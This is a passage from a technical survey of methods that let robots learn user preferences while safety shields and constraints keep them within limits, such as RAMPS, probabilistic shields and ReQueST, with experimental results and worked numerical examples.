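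The user still has to check the result. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has models explain which part of the sentence each part of the formula represents, and discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines. The explanations are sensible, but English text did not help Siu and colleagues' participants, so it would be worth testing whether these explanations help.

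Preferences are harder to translate than rules. The preference "Keep your distance from people if it doesn't take too long" gives no number for the distance or the delay. A translator has to invent both, and the owner is then back to checking numbers she could not supply.

### Comparisons from real drivers

Karagulle and colleagues tested their weighted formulas with eight people in each of two simulated driving scenarios. In one, a car approached a stop sign, and in the other, it approached a pedestrian on a crossing. The researchers simulated 100 lawful trajectories for each scenario and made 50 pairs from them, leaving out pairs that looked too similar to tell apart. Participants chose the car they preferred in each pair. The program learned from 35 of a participant's answers and predicted the other 15, and the researchers repeated this with ten random splits. The table gives the average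 share of correct predictions on the pairs left out of training:

| Method | Stop sign | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted formula, random search | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| Weighted formula, gradient search | 72.4% | did not finish |
| Bradley–Terry model | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% |

People can therefore supply comparisons that predict their later choices reasonably well. The methods differ very little. An advantage of three percentage points is less than half a pair in a test set of 15, and with only eight participants it could easily be due to chance. The reason to use the weighted formula is its safety guarantee, and the study shows only that the guarantee did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

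In the stop sign scenario, participants answered the same 50 questions twice, and all the methods predicted less well for people whose answers were less consistent. Inconsistency limits how well any algorithm can predict a person's answers. Suppose a user has a fixed preference but picks the wrong clip 10 per cent of the time, independently of the clips. She gives the same answer twice on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of the pairs, and a perfect model of her preference would match only 90 per cent of her answers. Some of the failures in this scenario may therefore come from the participants' inconsistency rather than the models.

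The researchers also concluded that 50 pairs could be overwhelming. Their next study tried to reduce the number by choosing the questions more carefully.

### Choosing informative questions

Suppose a program has to estimate the delivery robot's penalty p for each second near a person, which should be between 0 and 16. Each second of travel has a penalty of 1. The program shows the owner two clips, and in one of them the robot takes eight seconds longer but spends one second less near people. If she prefers the slower clip, p must be above 8, and if she prefers the faster one, it must be below 8. Either answer halves the range, so ten such answers would narrow it to 16/2¹⁰, or about 0.016. In general, ten ideal yes-or-no answers can separate 1,024 candidates.

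People sometimes answer wrongly. If each answer has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. In information theory, one bit is the information in a perfect answer to a question that splits the candidates evenly. With 10 per cent errors, an answer carries at most 0.53 bits, so the program needs about 10/0.53 = 19 answers to identify one of 1,024 candidates reliably. With 20 per cent errors, it needs about 36. If the error rate is 10 per cent but the user also can't choose in 14 per cent of pairs, and the program learns nothing from those ties, it needs to ask about 22 questions.

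The last questions in a perfect halving sequence would also be the hardest, because the two clips would be almost equally good in the owner's eyes. A program should therefore look for questions on which the candidates disagree and on which each candidate expects a clear answer. Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues, in *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), do this as follows:

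1. The program draws a finite set of random weights for the safety formula and treats them all as equally likely.
2. For each possible question, it uses the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate how likely a user with each set of weights would be to choose the first clip.
3. It asks the question with the highest expected information gain, H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction), where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) measures how uncertain an answer with probability q is.
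4. It multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the probability that those weights gave to the user's answer, rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and returns to step 2.

If half of the candidates give the first clip a 95 per cent chance of being preferred and the other half give it 5 per cent, the average prediction is 50 per cent. That average has an uncertainty of 1 bit, while each candidate's own uncertainty is only 0.29 bits, so the gain from asking the question is 0.71 bits. If the candidates instead predict 60 and 40 per cent, the average is still 50 per cent, but the gain is only 0.03 bits because the user would hardly know which clip to choose.

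If she chooses the first clip in the better question, the candidates that predicted this choice have 95 per cent of the probability. The others share the remaining 5 per cent and can gain more if later answers support them, unlike the formulas that Roy and Huang's method discards.

The method still needs an assumption about how decisive the user is. Multiplying all the outermost weights by ten leaves the ranking of clips unchanged but makes the predicted choices much more certain. The researchers set this scale themselves.

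Their selection method converged faster than random questions on simulated users with known weights. They then tested it with people in an immersive driving simulator, where a car approached a pedestrian crossing or overtook another vehicle. The learned weights agreed with 94 per cent of the answers used for training and 79 per cent of those used for validation, or 86 per cent when the researchers counted only high-confidence results. The drop between training and validation suggests that the weights partly fit chance features of individual answers. However, Christiano and colleagues found that random questions are not always worse in practice.

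### Adding a reason to each comparison

A program may also learn more from each question if users explain their choices in writing, as they do in *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024). The language model GPT-4 reads the explanation along with a list of features the designer chose, such as speed and distance to people. For each feature the user mentions, the model reports whether she approved and whether the value was high or low. The program then finds the part of the preferred clip where that feature was highest or lowest, and trains the reward network to score that part higher if she approved and lower if she didn't.

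Holk and colleagues recruited 43 people online and excluded three who failed an attention check. The remaining 40 watched pairs of videos of a robot moving among three people towards a goal. They had to imagine being one of those people and judge how comfortable they felt and how well the robot reached its goal. Each answered 20 questions in about 25 minutes. Half also had a text box for their reasons. The researchers trained one reward function on each group's 400 answers.

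The robot trained with reasons reached a reward of just above 0.8, while the one trained on choices alone levelled off at around 0.6. However, participants did not rate the trained robots, so it is unknown whether they would have liked the result. Pooling the answers of 20 people also hides individual tastes. If half of a group wants a fast robot and the other half a slow one, a single reward function cannot satisfy both.

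Participants in the study chose neither video in 13.75 per cent of cases and gave a reason for 61 per cent of the preferences they did express. GPT-4 agreed with a human reader on the feature in 86 per cent of cases, on the user's approval or disapproval in 77 per cent, and on whether the value was high or low in 80 per cent. These percentages match 30, 27 and 28 correct out of 35, so the check may have been very small. About 12 per cent of the features GPT-4 reported were not in the user's explanation.

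As with sliders, the designer's list limits which preferences the method can capture. It covered only speed, distance to people and distance to the goal, so GPT-4 would have had no way to represent a complaint about noise.

### Picking outcomes instead of weights

There is much less evidence from real people to support choosing weights. In *Learning a Policy from User Preferences*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Zeng (2025) has the user choose outcomes instead of weights. The program trains a set of policies and shows her their Pareto front. She picks her favourite, and the program narrows its search to policies that improve on it. After each round of training she picks again, and she may return to an earlier outcome if she has changed her mind. The manager of the office robot could choose a day with some parcels and some watering without knowing which weights, if any,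 would produce it.

Zeng used an artificial utility function to score each outcome in place of a person. The method found a preferred policy faster than methods without interaction when the function strongly favoured one objective, but it sometimes got stuck on a policy that was better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The experiment doesn't show whether people would choose consistently from a list of outcomes, or how many they could compare before giving up.

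### What simulated users can show

Much of the evidence for preference learning comes from experiments in which programs supply the preferences by following a known rule, including those by Roy and Huang, Tien and colleagues, and Zeng. The studies with people are smaller.

Researchers have a good reason besides cost to use simulated users. When a learned formula fails to predict a real driver's choice, the driver may have made a mistake, the formula may be unable to express her preference, or the search may have missed the best weights. It is hard to tell which, because nobody knows her true weights. A simulated user has known weights and makes no mistakes unless the researcher adds them, so the researcher can test the algorithm separately from human error. Tien and colleagues could detect the faults in their reward functions only because they had the true ones for comparison. There is little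 reason to expect an algorithm that fails with an error-free simulated user to work with people, who get tired and make mistakes.

Success with a simulated user is weaker evidence, because the simulation may share the algorithm's assumptions. If simulated answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula and the program assumes the same formula, the test cannot show how well the program works when people choose differently. In one of Holk and colleagues' simulations, a robot had to run forward, and the simulated user cited forward speed to explain its choices. With these explanations, the program learned faster from 200 comparisons than ordinary preference learning did from 400. A real user might give no reason, or name a feature that has little to do with her choice.

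Adding random errors makes a simulation more realistic, but it doesn't reproduce people's systematic errors. Holk and colleagues had their simulated user answer wrongly 10 per cent of the time. If such errors are independent, asking each question three times and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to 2.8 per cent. Repetition would help less with the tendency to say yes that Siu and colleagues measured. Someone who overlooks a loophole in a formula is likely to overlook it again, so asking again would mostly increase the program's confidence in the wrong answer.

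## How safety limits and learned preferences fit together

A robot that learns the wrong preference may annoy its owner, but a robot that learns the wrong safety limit may hurt someone. Researchers combine learned preferences with safety limits in three main ways:

- They put a shield around an agent that learns from the user. The user's answers shape the reward, and the shield enforces its rules whatever the reward is.
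- They put the learned weights inside a safety formula, as Karagulle and colleagues do. The weights rank trajectories but cannot lift an unsafe one above a safe one.
- They measure danger with a cost function, a second score kept apart from the reward, and train the agent to earn as much reward as it can while the cost stays below a limit.

In the cost-based version, the goal is to find the policy π that maximizes J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d, where J_r is the expected total reward, J_c the expected total cost and d the limit. A common method trains the agent on r − λc, raising λ when the average cost is above d and lowering λ when it is below. If a collision costs 1 and d is 0.01, the agent may collide on average once in every hundred runs. When the learned reward favours speed, the agent can earn more reward by using up this allowance. It may collide far more often early in training, before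 it has learned which actions are costly.

A shield can prevent collisions during training too, but it needs a model that predicts which actions lead to harm.

### How RAMPS chooses a safe action

The shield for the water tank came from a game with 602 states. No algorithm can list the states of a simulated humanoid, which takes 348 numbers to describe. Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding*, present RAMPS, a shield for systems of this size. It learns a linear model of how the system moves:

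z′ = Az + Bu + c + w.

Here z is the current state, u the action and z′ the next state. RAMPS learns A, B and c from data, and w is the model's error, which should never exceed a bound ε. The dynamics of legged robots are nonlinear, so one version of RAMPS uses a Koopman model, in which a neural network adds features to the state, chosen so that a linear model fits better.

For each safety limit, a control barrier function h(z) gives the margin that remains before the system breaks the limit. RAMPS requires

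h(predicted next state) ≥ βh(z) + error allowance,

with β between 0 and 1. Suppose β is 0.9, the error allowance is 5 centimetres, and the delivery robot is 1 metre further from a person than its minimum distance. The model must then predict a margin of at least 95 centimetres at the next step, which leaves at least 90 if the prediction is wrong by the full allowance. The margin can shrink by a tenth at each step, but it cannot run out.

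A safety check that looks only one step ahead is not enough when actions take time to have an effect. Suppose a robot is 3 metres from a limit, approaches it at 1.5 metres per step and can reduce its speed by 0.5 metres per step at each step. Braking affects the robot's position only one step later, so the next margin will be 1.5 metres whatever the robot does, and a one-step check allows it to continue at full speed. If the robot brakes at once, its margin goes from 3 metres to 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and it stops exactly at the limit. If it waits one step, its margin goes to 1.5, 0 and −1, which is past the limit.

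RAMPS therefore checks the margin at several future steps, up to five in the experiments. It cannot check much further ahead because errors add up. In this example, an error in the speed shifts every later position, so an allowance of 5 centimetres for one step grows to 15 for two steps and 75 for five. At each step, RAMPS searches for the longest horizon over which a safe plan exists. It then picks the plan whose first action is closest to the one the agent proposed, carries out only that action, and repeats the search at the next step. If it finds no safe plan, a backup policy takes over.

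RAMPS measures the distance between actions in the units of the controls. Suppose the robot can avoid a person by reducing its speed by 0.4, by steering by 0.3 or by any mix in between. The closest safe action reduces the speed by 0.14 and steers by 0.19. An owner who wants the robot to slow down and never swerve would instead reduce the speed by 0.4. Even a shield built only for safety therefore imposes a preference among safe actions whenever it intervenes.

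### Violations during training

Ambadkar and colleagues tested RAMPS on a pendulum and four legged robots from Safety-Gymnasium, a public benchmark. They compared it with three cost-based algorithms (SauteRL, CUP and P3O) and with SPICE, an earlier shield from *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022). The original SPICE failed on all four legged robots, so they also gave it their Koopman model. The table shows the total number of safety violations during training:

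| Method | Pendulum | Hopper | Cheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SauteRL | 91 ± 22 | 703 ± 78 | 183 ± 25 | 1,221 ± 203 | 319 ± 106 |
| CUP | 184 ± 225 | 673 ± 63 | 122 ± 22 | 1,883 ± 221 | 172 ± 90 |
| P3O | 173 ± 166 | 620 ± 6 | 185 ± 8 | 1,481 ± 446 | 183 ± 45 |
| SPICE, Koopman model | 87 ± 8 | 459 ± 105 | 169 ± 70 | failed | failed |
| RAMPS, simple linear model, PPO | 69 ± 6 | 193 ± 44 | 7 ± 7 | 162 ± 42 | 137 ± 134 |
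| RAMPS, Koopman model, PPO | 53 ± 6 | 172 ± 15 | 26 ± 17 | 111 ± 23 | 154 ± 25 |
| RAMPS, Koopman model, SAC | 25 ± 26 | 49 ± 10 | 21 ± 4 | 242 ± 38 | 11 ± 7 |

On the ant, RAMPS with a Koopman model and PPO had 91 per cent fewer violations than the best cost-based method. On the humanoid, RAMPS's results with PPO overlap those of CUP and P3O. With SAC, another learning algorithm, RAMPS had only 11 violations, but SauteRL and P3O are built on PPO, so the choice of algorithm may explain part of the difference. A harder humanoid test limited 21 speeds at once. RAMPS had 256 violations and earned a reward of about 5,000, while the cost-based methods had more than 3,000 violations and earned about 500.

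On the cheetah, the agent committed the fewest violations with the simple linear model, but it also earned less reward. The model's predictions were less accurate, so the shield needed a larger error allowance and changed the agent's actions more. A poor model can therefore keep the robot safe but make it do less of what the user wants.

All these agents trained on the benchmark's own rewards, so the experiments do not test a shield around an agent that learns from people. The shield calculates safe actions without using the reward, so it should work with a learned one, but learning may be harder. Ambadkar and colleagues attribute PPO's instability on the humanoid to the shield carrying out actions that the policy did not choose. A reward network would have a related problem if the user saw only shielded clips. It would get no feedback on collisions, so its scores for them would be unreliable,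 which would matter if someone later removed the shield.

### What the guarantee assumes

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that the system never breaks a limit if a safe plan exists at every step and the model's error never exceeds ε. In their tests, a safe plan existed in more than 98 per cent of steps. The theorem does not cover a run that includes any step without one.

They estimate ε from a sample of N errors, choosing a value that a share q of the sample does not exceed. They then prove that, if a safe plan always exists, the probability of staying safe for K steps is at least 1 − Kf, where

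f = 1 − q + 1/(2N)^(1/3) + a smaller term.

The RAMPS paper recommends setting q at 0.99. With N = 10,000, f is about 0.047 and the guaranteed probability falls to zero within 22 steps. Even with unlimited data, it reaches zero after 100 steps. This is a worst-case bound, and RAMPS did much better in practice, so its violation counts are stronger evidence for the method than the theorem is. The proof also assumes that the errors are independent samples from one distribution, but a learning agent keeps changing which states it visits and may reach some where the model is less accurate.

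The error allowance is still essential: when the researchers removed it, violations continued throughout training whatever the other settings. Other groups handle model error differently. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) sets some data aside to certify each new version of the shield, a method that works with any learning algorithm. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) use a model that estimates its own uncertainty, and switch to a backup policy when the model predicts a violation. They also use the model to train the policy.

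### From yes-or-no penalties to graded costs

RAMPS builds on SPARKD, which Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues describe in *Safer Policies via Affine Representations using Koopman Dynamics*. SPARKD also learns a linear model, but it works backwards from each limit. It substitutes the model into "the system is safe at step 5" until only the current state and the next five actions remain, which gives a condition those actions must meet. On the hopper, SPARKD had 161 violations, about as many as RAMPS with PPO. The cost-based methods had almost the same hopper results in both papers, so the two counts seem comparable, and RAMPS does not seem safer than SPARKD on every robot.

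SPARKD also measures how serious a predicted violation is. Sometimes the next action is safe but no plan is certain to stay safe for five steps. SPARKD then relaxes the later limits by "slack" amounts s₁, s₂ and so on, and penalizes each one very heavily. It allows no slack for the first action. The slack is zero when the plan meets the limit and grows with the size of the predicted violation.

Slack is an obvious candidate for the continuous costs that Ambadkar plans to derive from his shields' safety analysis, although his outline gives no formula or results. The cost-based methods in his experiments received a cost of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so passing a person with 2 centimetres to spare would get the same cost as passing with 2 metres. If a policy hits someone in one run out of 1,000, a batch of 100 runs has a 90 per cent chance of containing no collision, and the agent learns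 nothing about safety from such a batch. With a graded cost, the agent can also learn from near misses.

In the RAMPS experiments, the cost-based methods did not learn a safe or useful policy in the time available when they had only a sparse, yes-or-no cost. The researchers had to end each run at the first violation and subtract 100 points from the reward. These results don't prove that graded costs would work better, because that penalty is also all-or-nothing.

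With graded costs, the designer must again choose numbers. If a near miss costs 0.1 and a collision costs 1, ten near misses count the same as one collision toward a limit on the total. A graded cost also discourages the robot from using space that the safety rule allows. Some owners would welcome the extra distance, but others would rather have the parcel sooner, so a designer who sets the scale makes that choice for them.

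### Limits on the probability of harm

In many places, no action is completely safe. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use a probabilistic shield with a relative threshold instead of a fixed ε. It still calculates risk by assuming the safest possible behaviour after each action, but it allows an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ risk of the safest action.

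With δ = 1, the agent may take only the safest actions. With δ = 0.5, it may take up to twice the smallest possible risk, and with δ = 0, it may do anything.

A strict shield can leave the agent stuck, so Jansen and colleagues loosen it by lowering δ when the agent stops making progress, and restore δ when progress resumes. In *Pac-Man*, the shield looked ten steps ahead. Across 300 training games in a small maze with one ghost, it raised the share of wins from 4 to 84 per cent. With three ghosts, the share rose only from 1 to 7 per cent, because the agent often needed more than ten steps' warning to avoid being surrounded. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16 to 71 per cent.

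Loosening the shield in this way lets the reward affect the safety limit. The delivery robot is most likely to stop making progress when the corridor is crowded, which is when a looser shield is most dangerous. If the robot learned its reward from an impatient owner, her impatience could affect when the shield loosens.

Small permitted risks can also add up. Suppose the robot must pass 20 doorways, with a 0.1 per cent risk of a collision at each if it goes slowly and 1 per cent if it hurries. Hurrying through only the first doorway raises the total risk from about 2 to 2.9 per cent. A shield with δ = 0.5 allows this because the risk less than doubles. The same comparison at each later doorway allows the robot to hurry through all of the first 12, which brings the total risk to about 12 per cent. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make a violation likely.

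In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that no shield can always keep the total risk within a limit and also allow every policy that respects it. Suppose a lift takes the robot to one of two floors with equal probability. Each floor has a shortcut with a 10 per cent risk of a collision, and the overall limit is 5 per cent. A policy that takes the shortcut on only one of the floors has a 5 per cent risk, which is acceptable, but a policy that takes it on whichever floor the robot reaches has a 10 per cent risk. A shield that allows every acceptable policy must allow the shortcut on both floors, so it also allows the unacceptable policy.

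A safe shield can allow the shortcut on one floor, or half the time on both, but either option uses up all the allowed risk. Heck and colleagues build such shields from a record of the agent's choices, adding each choice if the total risk stays within the limit. The order matters because a choice added early can use up the risk that a more useful one needs. An owner could order the choices by her preferences without changing the limit. But the shield must not change during a run. If it permitted the shortcut on whichever floor the robot reached, the total risk would again be 10 per cent.

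In a drone simulation, an unshielded agent had a 24 per cent chance of crashing. Under a 20 per cent limit on crash risk, one version of an older shield allowed all the agent's choices and so did not reduce the risk. A shield that learned between runs kept the risk at 16 per cent and allowed 54 per cent of the choices, while one that permitted no avoidable risk allowed only 21 per cent. The shields' safety guarantees require a complete and correct model of the environment.

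### Preferences inside the shield

*Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations* (Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues, 2023) builds the user's preferences into the shield. If the agent proposes an unsafe action, the shield replaces it with a random safe one. The shield then looks up the action the user would prefer in that state. It carries out the preferred action if it is safe and its estimated future reward, or Q-value, is at least as high as that of the action it would replace.

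The researchers tested this with 26 people at the University of Naples. Each participant placed obstacles and a goal on a grid and chose one of four preferences for the robot: passing obstacles clockwise, passing them anticlockwise, keeping to the north or keeping to the south. Participants then watched four versions of the robot. One used the preference, one explained its actions, one did both and one did neither. Participants rated how well they understood the robot's movements, how well they could predict them and how far the robot met their expectations. The researchers combined these ratings into a transparency score.

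The robot that both followed the preference and explained itself had the highest transparency score, and participants also rated it safer and more comfortable to be around. Neither explaining alone nor following the preference alone brought a significant improvement over the ordinary robot, though the robot that only followed the preference scored higher than the one that only explained itself. The researchers suggest that people may feel disregarded when a robot asks for a preference, ignores it and then explains why it did something else. They measured impressions of safety, not accidents, and did not directly ask participants whether they got the behaviour they wanted.

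The Q-value condition makes the preference weak. Once the agent has learned accurate values and picks the best action, a preferred action can replace it only if it is equally good. If the delivery robot's reward counts only time, the shield will never send it through the slower side passage. The preference matters more early in training, when the agent's value estimates are still rough. Preferences for north and clockwise sped up learning because they led towards the goal, while preferences for south and anticlockwise slowed it down.

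A designer could instead enforce the preference like a safety rule, however much reward the robot loses. A robot that always took the side passage would also stop collecting experience in the corridor, so it could not learn that the corridor had become quiet. If a rule requires the robot to keep 1.5 metres from everyone and people approach from both sides, there may be no action that the shield allows. The shield then needs a priority order that relaxes the preferred distance before allowing any risk of collision.

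A compromise would be to take the preferred action if doing so reduces the reward by no more than a fixed amount, such as the equivalent of 30 seconds of travel time. The owner would again have to set that amount.

### Asking about imagined danger

Users can also help to define what is unsafe, but a robot that learns only from its own runs may have to cause an accident before anyone can label it as one. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) presents ReQueST, a method that asks about imagined behaviour instead. It starts with a model of how the world responds to actions, trained on random movements or safe demonstrations. It uses this model to generate four kinds of imagined run:

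- runs on which several reward networks disagree most, because the user's answers there are the most informative
- runs with the highest predicted reward, which can reveal behaviour that the networks wrongly favour
- runs with the lowest predicted reward, which are likely to include unsafe states
- runs that differ most from earlier ones.

The user labels each step with a reward, and the networks learn from these labels. A real agent begins to act only when the user is satisfied, and it uses the same model to plan ahead.

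In one experiment, the agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. It started near one corner in training but near the opposite corner, close to the trap, in testing. Methods that learned from the agent's own runs found the goal quickly but never learned about the trap. ReQueST generated hypothetical runs into the trap, and its agent never entered it in testing. ReQueST also did better than the other methods in a car-racing game with image input.

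Both tests used simulated users. Real users would have to assign a number to every step, which is harder than choosing between two clips. The approach also depends on the model generating realistic accidents. If its training data contain only safe demonstrations, it may have no basis for predicting what happens when the robot drives into a glass door. DeepMind found that the method has to balance realistic questions against informative ones, and that the right balance varies by task.

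### Whether answers should move the limit

Users often know about dangers that the designer doesn't. The owner of the delivery robot may know that a colleague has poor eyesight or that the cleaner leaves a ladder by the stairs. A fixed rule that omits these facts can be enforced perfectly and still lead to an injury. People also differ in what feels safe. Angelopoulos and colleagues cite work by Marta and colleagues, who built shields from human feedback so that people would perceive a simulated robot as safe. SPARKD can apply a new limit without retraining its model.

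One objection is that the person who answers may not be the one at risk. An owner in a hurry may accept a smaller distance on behalf of everyone in the corridor. Another is that dangerous cases are rare, so a few mistakes matter more. If 1 per cent of 300 labels concern a particular hazard, only three labels describe it. With a 10 per cent error rate, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. Training can then push the agent towards any place where the learned limit is too loose. ReQueST's high-reward runs are meant to expose such places in advance, but this works only if the model can simulate them and the user recognises the danger.

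These objections are much stronger against loosening a limit than against tightening it. If the owner wrongly declares a room off limits, the robot usually just takes a longer route. A system could therefore let users add restrictions while keeping every fixed rule. Someone responsible for the people at risk would have to give approval before a rule is relaxed. Some needlessly strict rules would remain, but an unnecessary detour is easier to correct than an injury.

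Tightening the rules can sometimes cause harm. If an owner bans the robot from the stairwell, it may have no way to clear a fire exit, so the fixed rules must take priority over the added ones when they conflict. Neither Angelopoulos and colleagues nor DeepMind tested whether users can add sensible restrictions, or how many they would add before the robot could no longer do its job.

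## Adapting when preferences change

What the delivery robot has learned about its owner this month may be wrong next month. She may give the robot to a colleague who cares only about speed, or want it to use the corridor on days when visitors fill the side passage. She may also change her mind, perhaps because she has got used to the robot.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk et al., 2026) illustrates these three cases with an assistant that serves drinks. On the first day it has no information about its user, Kate, so it asks and learns that she likes Coke. Later she is sleepy and wants tea, and later still her taste shifts to coffee. The assistant can detect that it lacks information about a new user. In the other two cases it relies on its memory and is confident in a wrong answer, so it has no reason to ask and Kate has to correct it afterwards.

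Their agent is a language model that keeps notes on each user, asks a question if the notes don't cover a request, and revises them after a correction. They prove that if preferences change K times over T tasks, an agent that ignores corrections makes a number of mistakes proportional to T. An agent that updates after its first mistake makes at most one per change, as long as the correction fixes everything out of date in its notes. If the robot's owner has stopped liking both the corridor and the chime, a complaint about the corridor fixes only half of what is out of date. On benchmarks for handling objects and online shopping, combining questions with corrections worked better than either alone.

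### What a change costs

An agent need not start from scratch with each new user. In a web study of assisted feeding, *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025) kept the robot's planning constraints fixed and learned each participant's preferences within them. Over successive meals, the method got better at predicting which dip participants wanted, how they would signal that they were ready, and how much the robot should talk.

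Sharing one policy among several users is harder. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) simulates a delivery task in which users correct a single policy as it runs. One user wants the robot to pass through a low gap in a wall. Two want it to use the high gap, and one of those two also wants it to move slowly. Another wants the object just outside the goal area, so a robot that obeys this user fails the task. All the corrections go into the same neural network, so removing one person's influence later is a research problem in itself.

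An agent may not need to learn anything new for a new situation if the preference already includes a condition, such as "use the corridor when the side passage is busy". People can also add conditions in words. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants typed corrections to a simulated robot arm until it learned to follow preferences such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The researchers had assigned these preferences in advance, so participants didn't have to work out what they themselves wanted.

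The table compares what each form of preference requires after a change. The measurements come from the experiments in earlier sections.

| Form of preference | What a change requires | Measured | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for an adjustable policy | New weights as input, no retraining | Up to 5 million training steps, once, for D3PO | How long a user needs to find weights she likes |
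| Weights in a safety formula | New answers, a new search for weights, a new plan | 50 comparisons per driver; up to four hours of computation for the Formula 1 races | How many answers are enough after a change |
| A learned formula | New labels, a new search, a retrained agent | 12 to 16 labels from a simulated teacher | Labelling by real users; retraining |
| A learned reward | New comparisons and a retrained agent | 700 comparisons for a simulated robot, or 35 to 58 minutes of a person's time | How much of this the old answers could save |
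| A formula the user wrote | An edit, then a retrained agent or a new shield | 390 seconds for an average AutoSpec run in small mazes | How long a correct edit takes |

Nearly all of these figures are for learning from scratch. Adapting might be easier, because the robot can already open doors and avoid people, or harder, because the user's old answers are now misleading. Karagulle and colleagues tested reversed preferences, but not with a real user who had changed her mind.

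Giving the agent new inputs takes the least effort when those inputs can express the changed preference. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey, notes that explicit force limits have the same advantage but warns that a wrong preference about force can become a safety problem.

### Changing a shield while the robot runs

The owner may also want to add a task, such as stopping regularly at the mailroom. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, present a shield that can take on such an objective without any change to the trained policy. It works as follows:

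1. A program represents the robot's world as a graph of states, actions and possible outcomes. It doesn't need to know the probabilities or the rewards.
2. From the graph and the objective, an algorithm computes a strategy template, which contains three kinds of rule. The robot must never take an "unsafe" action. It must eventually stop taking "co-live" actions. A "live group" is a set of actions, and if the robot keeps returning to places where they are available, it must keep taking at least one of them.
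3. As the robot runs, the shield counts how often it has taken each co-live action and how often it has passed up each live group since last using it.
4. At each step, the policy assigns a probability to every action. The shield sets unsafe actions to 0, subtracts γ times the count from co-live actions and adds γ times the count to actions in a live group. It rescales the results to add up to 1, removes any action at or below a threshold θ, and rescales again.

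An ordinary strategy prescribes what to do in each state, whereas a template permits any strategy that follows its rules, leaving room for the policy's choices and for further objectives.

For example, at one junction the policy sends the robot towards the office door with probability 0.9 and towards the mailroom with probability 0.1. The owner adds "visit the mailroom again and again", and the mailroom turn becomes a live group. With γ = 0.1, after five missed turns the mailroom has a value of 0.6 and the door has 0.9, so the robot has a 40 per cent chance of turning towards the mailroom. With γ = 1, the values are 5.1 and 0.9, and the chance is 85 per cent. If θ is 0.05, the shield forces the turn after 170 misses in a row with γ = 0.1 and after 17 with γ = 1. The count returns to zero once the robot takes the turn.

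To add another objective, the program computes a template for it and merges it with the existing template, resolving any conflicts between their rules. To replace an objective, it could drop the old template and merge the others again. If a corridor closes permanently, the program marks entering it as unsafe and adjusts the other rules.

The guarantee survives an update only if the robot can still meet all the objectives from where it is. For example, it cannot reach a mailroom on the other side of a door that has just locked behind it. Anand and colleagues argue that most robots can retrace their steps, so new places to visit rarely cause this problem. New prohibitions are riskier, because the robot may already be somewhere it cannot leave without breaking them.

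For objectives like the mailroom visits, they prove that small enough values of γ and θ keep the robot's reward as close as desired to what it earned without the shield. The proof requires that the robot can meet the objective from every state. If the reward is an average over an endless run, the robot must also be able to reach every state from every other state.

The main experiment used 383 random grids, between 5 and 13 cells wide. The robot had learned to collect reward in one region, and the shield had to make it keep visiting another. Anand and colleagues compared their template shield with a naive one that adds randomness to the policy so that the robot eventually wanders into the required region. Over 100,000 steps, the template shield produced far more visits with a similar average reward. Raising γ increased the visits and reduced the reward, most sharply when the two regions were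 far apart. The researchers could not compare their shield with the closest earlier ones because that software was unavailable.

A user can add objectives through a graphical interface while the robot is running. The experiments measured the trade-off between visits and reward, but not how long an update takes. In the worst case, the time to compute a template grows as a power of the number of states, and the exponent depends on the complexity of the objective. Updates could therefore be slow in a large building.

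One visit a year is logically enough to satisfy "again and again", so γ determines how often the robot actually visits. This makes the method useful for some preferences as well as for tasks. The owner could ask the robot to use the side passage again and again, then raise γ until it goes that way often enough. The strength of her preference is still a number, but she can adjust it while watching the result.

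### Telling a changed mind from a mistaken answer

The owner has always preferred clips of the side passage, but today she picks the corridor. If she answers wrongly 10 per cent of the time, this answer is nine times as likely if she has changed her mind as if she hasn't (0.9 against 0.1). A robot that started with a 1 per cent probability of a change should raise it to about 8 per cent. A second corridor answer raises it to 45 per cent, and a third to 88 per cent. If she answers wrongly 20 per cent of the time, three corridor answers raise it only to 39 per cent.

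This calculation assumes that her errors are independent and leaves out the situation in which she answered. If she gave all three answers on a morning when visitors filled the passage, her general preference may not have changed. The robot should ask again on a quiet day.

Any rule for detecting change must balance two errors. A robot that reacts quickly may discard good information after a few careless clicks, while one that waits keeps acting on an outdated preference. *DARLING* (2026), which deals with changing environments and rewards in general, analyses both errors for an agent that restarts learning whenever it detects a change. The agent also runs checks at regular intervals, which the delivery robot could do by occasionally repeating an old question.

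A simpler approach is to give recent answers more weight, as *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) does when training language models. If each new answer reduces the weight of all earlier ones by a tenth, the ten latest answers carry at least 65 per cent of the total weight. But the total never exceeds the weight of ten new answers, so the estimate stays noisy even if the owner's preference never changes.

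*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) addresses a different kind of drift. A person who rates an agent continuously as it acts may become stricter or more lenient over time. *Pref-GUIDE* converts these ratings into comparisons between moments close together, so that the person's standard has had little time to change between them.

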